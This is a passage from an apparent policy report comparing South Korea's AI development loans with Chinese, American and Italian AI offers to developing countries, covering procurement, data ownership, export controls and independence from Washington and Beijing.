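Open bidding matters most before the purchase. If the tender specifies results rather than a particular product, any qualified company can compete. If the loan is tied to South Korean suppliers, the borrower can at least insist on competing offers from several of them.

The bids should also cover the whole life of the system. Suppose one company asks for $20 million and then $3 million a year for maintenance, while another asks for $26 million and $1 million a year because it trains local engineers to do most of the repairs. Over ten years the first system costs $50 million and the second $36 million. A ministry that compares only the purchase prices will choose the system that costs more overall. Local engineers can also repair a fault in Dodoma without waiting for working hours in Seoul.

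Whether the country can switch suppliers depends on data ownership and open standards. The contract should give the ministry ownership of its records and the right to keep using any model the supplier trains on them. It should also require common data formats and software that runs on more than one company's chips. Without common formats, the ministry could own all its data and still be unable to move it to another system.

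Published accounts of the first projects cover little of this. The Tanzanian institute should train people who can maintain AI systems, which is the most encouraging feature of any project so far. But the reports do not mention open standards, data ownership or who may bid. Channel Africa does not explain what start-ups can take with them when their cloud vouchers end. The July strategy promises AI models that reflect local languages and cultures, and support for partner countries in building their own AI industries. Both would be easier with open models and local engineers, though 곽 reports no rule requiring them.

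Outside checks on the loans also look limited. South Korean embassies inspected 340 aid projects in 84 countries in 2025, but all were grants, and the K-AI package relies mainly on loans. The government plans to require every agency that carries out aid projects to name the people responsible and keep a history of each project. If it published the contracts as part of that record, a ministry considering the package could see what Tanzania had agreed to and ask for better terms.

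## How China, the United States and Italy offer AI to developing countries

A government that dislikes South Korea's terms can turn to China, the United States or Italy. China offers free models, training courses and membership of a new international organisation. The United States promotes complete AI systems from American companies, and Italy runs a small hub in Rome with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) to support African AI companies. By early December 2026, all three governments had announced much more than they had delivered. South Korea presents itself as a way to avoid depending on either the United States or China. This claim is believable for modest software, but not for data centres that run on American chips.

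### China's free models and new organisation

The most useful part of China's offer comes from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released many open-weight models. A health ministry that runs one on its own computers can keep patients' records in the country and pays only for machines and engineers. It also has much more control than it would if its staff used DeepSeek's app, which sends their questions to servers in China.

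The Chinese state has some influence on the models' answers. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese models give evasive answers to questions about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This would matter in a history tutor, though it hardly affects advice on growing maize. Users with enough skill can change this behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer such questions.

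President Xi Jinping wants the Chinese government to play a bigger part. On 13 September 2026, he announced five initiatives at a summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026), China would lead a BRICS community for open-source AI, support joint work on large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. This initiative has no budget or starting date. The other four cover a shared cloud platform, smart factories, engineer training and a partnership of special economic zones.

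Stan (2026) argues in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* that Xi's proposal failed to win over the other members, because the summit's joint declaration did not mention it. This is weak evidence, since the leaders issued the declaration the day before Xi's speech. A bigger doubt is whether China will keep its best models open. According to the headline of Stan's report, Beijing was considering curbs on its own models at the time. Existing copies would keep working, but countries that relied on them would gradually fall behind.

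Xi had been more specific in July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to the *Full text* (2026) of his speech in China Daily. If China spread the places evenly over 130 countries, each would get about eight a year. He also promised AI centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. South Korea plans six centres too, but its partners are banks that can finance what the centres recommend.

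Xi's third promise may help more people. He said 30 countries would be able to use MAZU, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A good flood warning helps people who have never used a chatbot, if it reaches them in time. Xi did not explain who would run the system in each country, or whether a government could keep running it without China's help.

The day before that speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, for cooperation on AI and AI governance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founders include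 Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, but no member of the European Union.

Governments have already signed the organisation's founding agreement and chosen a city for it, two steps that South Korea's UN-agency hub has not completed. It is less clear what members will get from the organisation. Part of the attraction is probably a say in the rules. Xi told the BRICS leaders that "international rules must be written by all countries", according to *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). This should appeal to governments that have had little influence over AI so far, but China proposed and hosts the organisation, which will have to show that its smaller members can overrule China.

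### American packages and their conditions

President Trump ordered the American programme in July 2025, with the stated aim of helping the United States compete. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued that the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it sells the technology to its allies. The administration now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program because it calls AI "Super Intelligence".

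Groups of companies can apply to have their packages promoted abroad under the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which was open from April to June. Each group must be able to supply five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. Customers can choose to buy only some of these layers.

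The buyer normally pays. Officials can introduce the sellers to foreign governments, speed up their export licence reviews and refer a deal to federal lenders, but they don't guarantee a licence or a loan. A grant, or a South Korean loan at well below market rates, would help a country such as Mozambique much more.

Control over data and models depends on the contract. According to a Federal Register notice summarising Trump's order, companies have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. A ministry could own its data centre or rent everything from an American cloud company that keeps control of it.

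The security conditions are stricter. The groups cannot include members, subcontractors or local partners that are from a "country of concern" or controlled by one. This legal category includes China. The groups also cannot use open-weight models from those countries. If a Kenyan ministry had built its farming service on one of Alibaba's models, an American group would have to replace the model before including the service in its package. The ministry could presumably still run the Chinese model separately.

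American companies must normally own and control the models in a package, and American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, though officials can make exceptions. South Korean companies could therefore supply memory chips or applications as junior members. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the main hardware or models, but only in a package for its own country. So a South Korean company could provide the main model in an American package for South Korea, but not in one for Tanzania.

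Buyers are also subject to American export controls. On 15 November the Commerce Department released new rules to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting American computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rules restrict chip exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. An African data centre that wanted American chips would have to check who owned its customers.

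The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers these countries more likely than usual to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The next day the department published its first list of packages, whose sellers get faster licence reviews, including for the newly required licences.

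The list contained 33 packages. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the government had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff to do the work. American diplomats can now offer the listed packages to foreign governments, but being on the list doesn't mean a package has been bought. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with single deals that don't cover all five layers.

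The software company Salesforce, one of the chosen sellers, offers a package that includes its own cloud and AI agents. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). This illustrates a criticism that Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had made in June in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, which argued that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic policy abroad, not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

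The largest recent American deal went to a very rich country. In late November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). It is unclear whether the deal is part of the export programme. The programme's call for proposals favours markets where American help could decide whether a country chooses American technology or a rival's. Poorer countries may therefore get more attention if they are also talking to China, while governments that have already chosen the United States have less bargaining power.

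### Italy's hub in Rome

Italy's AI Hub for Sustainable Development is a much smaller effort that works mainly with African companies. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP lead it. It grew out of Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of large, rich democracies, and is part of the Mattei Plan, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's programme of investment in Africa.

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development opened in Rome on 20 June 2025 with an event for more than 500 people. The organisers announced 25 partnerships, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *G7-endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development launches in Rome* (2025). UNDP reports that Italy and the EU also announced two agreements to support the hub, one with the European Commission and one with Microsoft. The hub has its own money to invest alongside African partners, but published accounts don't give the total.

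Its clearest offer so far was a six-month programme that gave young companies cloud computing credits, technical advice and introductions to partners abroad. NextBillion's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* describes places for 20 companies ready to use the compute and 100 at an earlier stage, from 14 African countries. The programme was due to end in March 2026. Companies had to apply, but the announcement contains no ban on Chinese partners like the American one.

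African founders can keep control of what they build, and some have shared it. UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026) reports that DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company that uses AI to check crops for disease, opened its basic model so that others could adapt it to their own crops. UNDP says the model now reaches millions of farmers, but does not explain how it counted them or say whether their harvests improved. DeepLeaf already had a product to share, so only part of the model's reach can be due to the hub.

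Another example is NextAV, a Tunisian company that sharpens satellite images. It took part in the compute programme and is now running a trial with Terna, which operates Italy's electricity grid, to see whether its images can help design and monitor infrastructure. Terna chose the problem, so the trial mainly addresses an Italian company's needs. NextAV could still benefit greatly, because a large foreign customer may be worth more to a young company than a grant.

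The other results are harder to judge because they are all reported by organisations that run or promote the hub, and there seems to be no independent evaluation yet. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the Italian side said that work with Kenya's agriculture ministry, two space agencies, Microsoft and others was producing "tangible industrial impacts" for small businesses, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Press Release Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026). UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that African companies signed seven partnerships with European industry in June.

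### The four offers compared

| | China | United States | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Free models, training, weather warnings | American AI systems, whole or in part | Compute credits, advice, business partners | Loans for AI and infrastructure, grants, advice |
| Who pays | Users pay to run the models; China presumably pays for training | Buyer, perhaps with a federal loan | Italy, UNDP, the European Commission and companies | Borrower repays loans; South Korea pays for grants |
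| Who controls models and data | Users, if they download the model | Depends on the contract | Mostly the African companies | Depends on the contract |
| What the recipient accepts | Models trained under Chinese rules | No Chinese partners or models in the package; export controls | Competitive selection | Possibly South Korean suppliers; American controls on advanced chips |
| Delivered by early December 2026 | Many models; an organisation with 29 founders | A list of 33 packages | A compute programme and small trials | Songdo centre; one approved fund project; a $170 million loan |

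South Korea's main advantage is finance. A country that can't afford an American data centre, and lacks the engineers to make good use of a free Chinese model, might get both the equipment and the training through a South Korean loan. But the loan would leave it in debt, unlike downloading a model or winning a place in the Rome programme.

A government can accept more than one of these offers. It could run a Chinese model in a data centre financed by South Korea, send officials on a course in Shanghai, and nominate start-ups for Italy's programme in Rome. The American rules are the main obstacle to combining offers in this way.

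### Is South Korea independent of Washington and Beijing?

South Korea can offer its own models, memory chips and engineers, and it has little power to put political pressure on its customers. It is harder to tell whether the United States or China could pressure those customers through South Korea.

Suppose a South Korean company wanted to build a data centre in Indonesia with Nvidia chips. Under the November rules, it would need an American licence to send the chips there, even from Seoul, so officials in Washington would decide whether the project could go ahead. An American cloud company could send the same chips to its own data centre in Jakarta without a licence, as long as it met the reporting requirements.

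The rules could also affect the development-bank hub. The Asian Development Bank lends to Indonesia and Thailand, and the Inter-American Development Bank lends to Brazil. Tanzania and Mozambique are not on the five-country list, but the American commerce secretary can add more countries.

A country that was refused a licence could still use the processors it already had. If Indonesia had 200 running when relations with Washington worsened, it could keep using them until they wore out. But it could not easily add more or replace them with newer ones, so its service would slowly fall behind.

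South Korean chips would only partly solve this problem. Companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI processors that could replace Nvidia's in some projects. But the United States also claims authority over many foreign chips made with American tools or software. In December 2024 it used that authority to restrict sales to China of the fast memory that AI processors need, including memory made in South Korea by Samsung and SK Hynix.

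Seoul has also chosen to tie its AI policy to Washington. It signed a technology agreement with the United States in October 2025 that covers cooperation on AI exports, and in December it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of AI hardware. The State Department launched another programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). South Korea's action plan provides for entering third markets with the United States and like-minded countries, which makes it hard for South Korea to be a neutral alternative in those markets.

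China also has influence over South Korea, as one of its biggest trading partners. In 2017 it punished South Korean businesses after Seoul let the United States install a missile-defence system. A South Korean company with large sales in China might hesitate to take part in a project that Beijing disliked. However, China has no equivalent of Nvidia to withhold from South Korea.

The claim to independence is much stronger for small projects. A medicine-tracking system or a text-message tutor can run on ordinary servers that attract little attention from export officials. South Korean developers have also published open-weight models, which a country can keep even if its relations with Seoul change. But Chinese open models offer the same protection, so South Korea would need to compete on how well its models handle local languages and how much support it provides with them.

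For data centres, South Korea is better described as an additional supplier than a neutral one. An additional supplier is still valuable because a ministry with American, Chinese and South Korean bids can get better terms than one with only two bids, even if two of the three bidders need Washington's permission to deliver. South Korea could make its offer more credible by telling borrowers, before they sign, which parts of a system need an American licence and what they could use instead.

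### What Rome suggests for a hub in South Korea

Italy hosted a hub and started useful work within a year, which is some encouragement for South Korea. But Italy's hub began with one ministry and one UN agency, while South Korea is trying to bring together nine international organisations. A first project with two or three of them would probably produce results sooner than a campus for all nine.

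The Rome hub also shows how easily the host country's companies become central. When the governor of South Chungcheong, a South Korean province, visited on 27 August 2026, the people who met him included several Italian officials and representatives of Terna and other Italian organisations. Terna presented its trial with NextAV. This is understandable, since the Italian partners are nearby and have money. But a hub in Songdo or Daejeon would be just as convenient for South Korean companies, and it would be farther from Africa than Rome is.

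The NextAV trial suggests that South Korean hospitals, ports and electricity companies could make good use of that convenience by buying or testing tools from African and Asian start-ups through the hub, as well as selling their own. This would be a practical answer to Ould Tah's demand that Africa do more than consume imported technology. The hub could also report how much its members had bought from developing countries.

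South Korea could improve on Italy's approach at little cost by reporting results better. The Italian government and UNDP mostly count partnerships, which are easy to announce and may lead to nothing. They could instead publish how many companies in the compute programme were still in business a year later, how many had paying customers, and how many could afford compute after their credits ran out. South Korea could ask its partners to collect these figures from the start.

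UNDP is involved in both projects, so it could share what it has learned in Rome. It could also end up running two similar programmes for two donors, each wanting its own launch events and list of partners. During his visit, the governor expressed interest in a separate agreement between his province and the Rome hub. If they signed one, an African company might have to apply to Rome, to the national hub in South Korea and to a South Korean province for much the same help.

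A hub that depends on its host country could lose support when the government changes. Italy must hold an election by the end of 2027, and a successor to Meloni's government might care less about the Mattei Plan. In South Korea, President Lee's single term ends in June 2030. If the UN-agency hub opened in 2028, it would have about two years to become useful enough for the next president to keep funding it.
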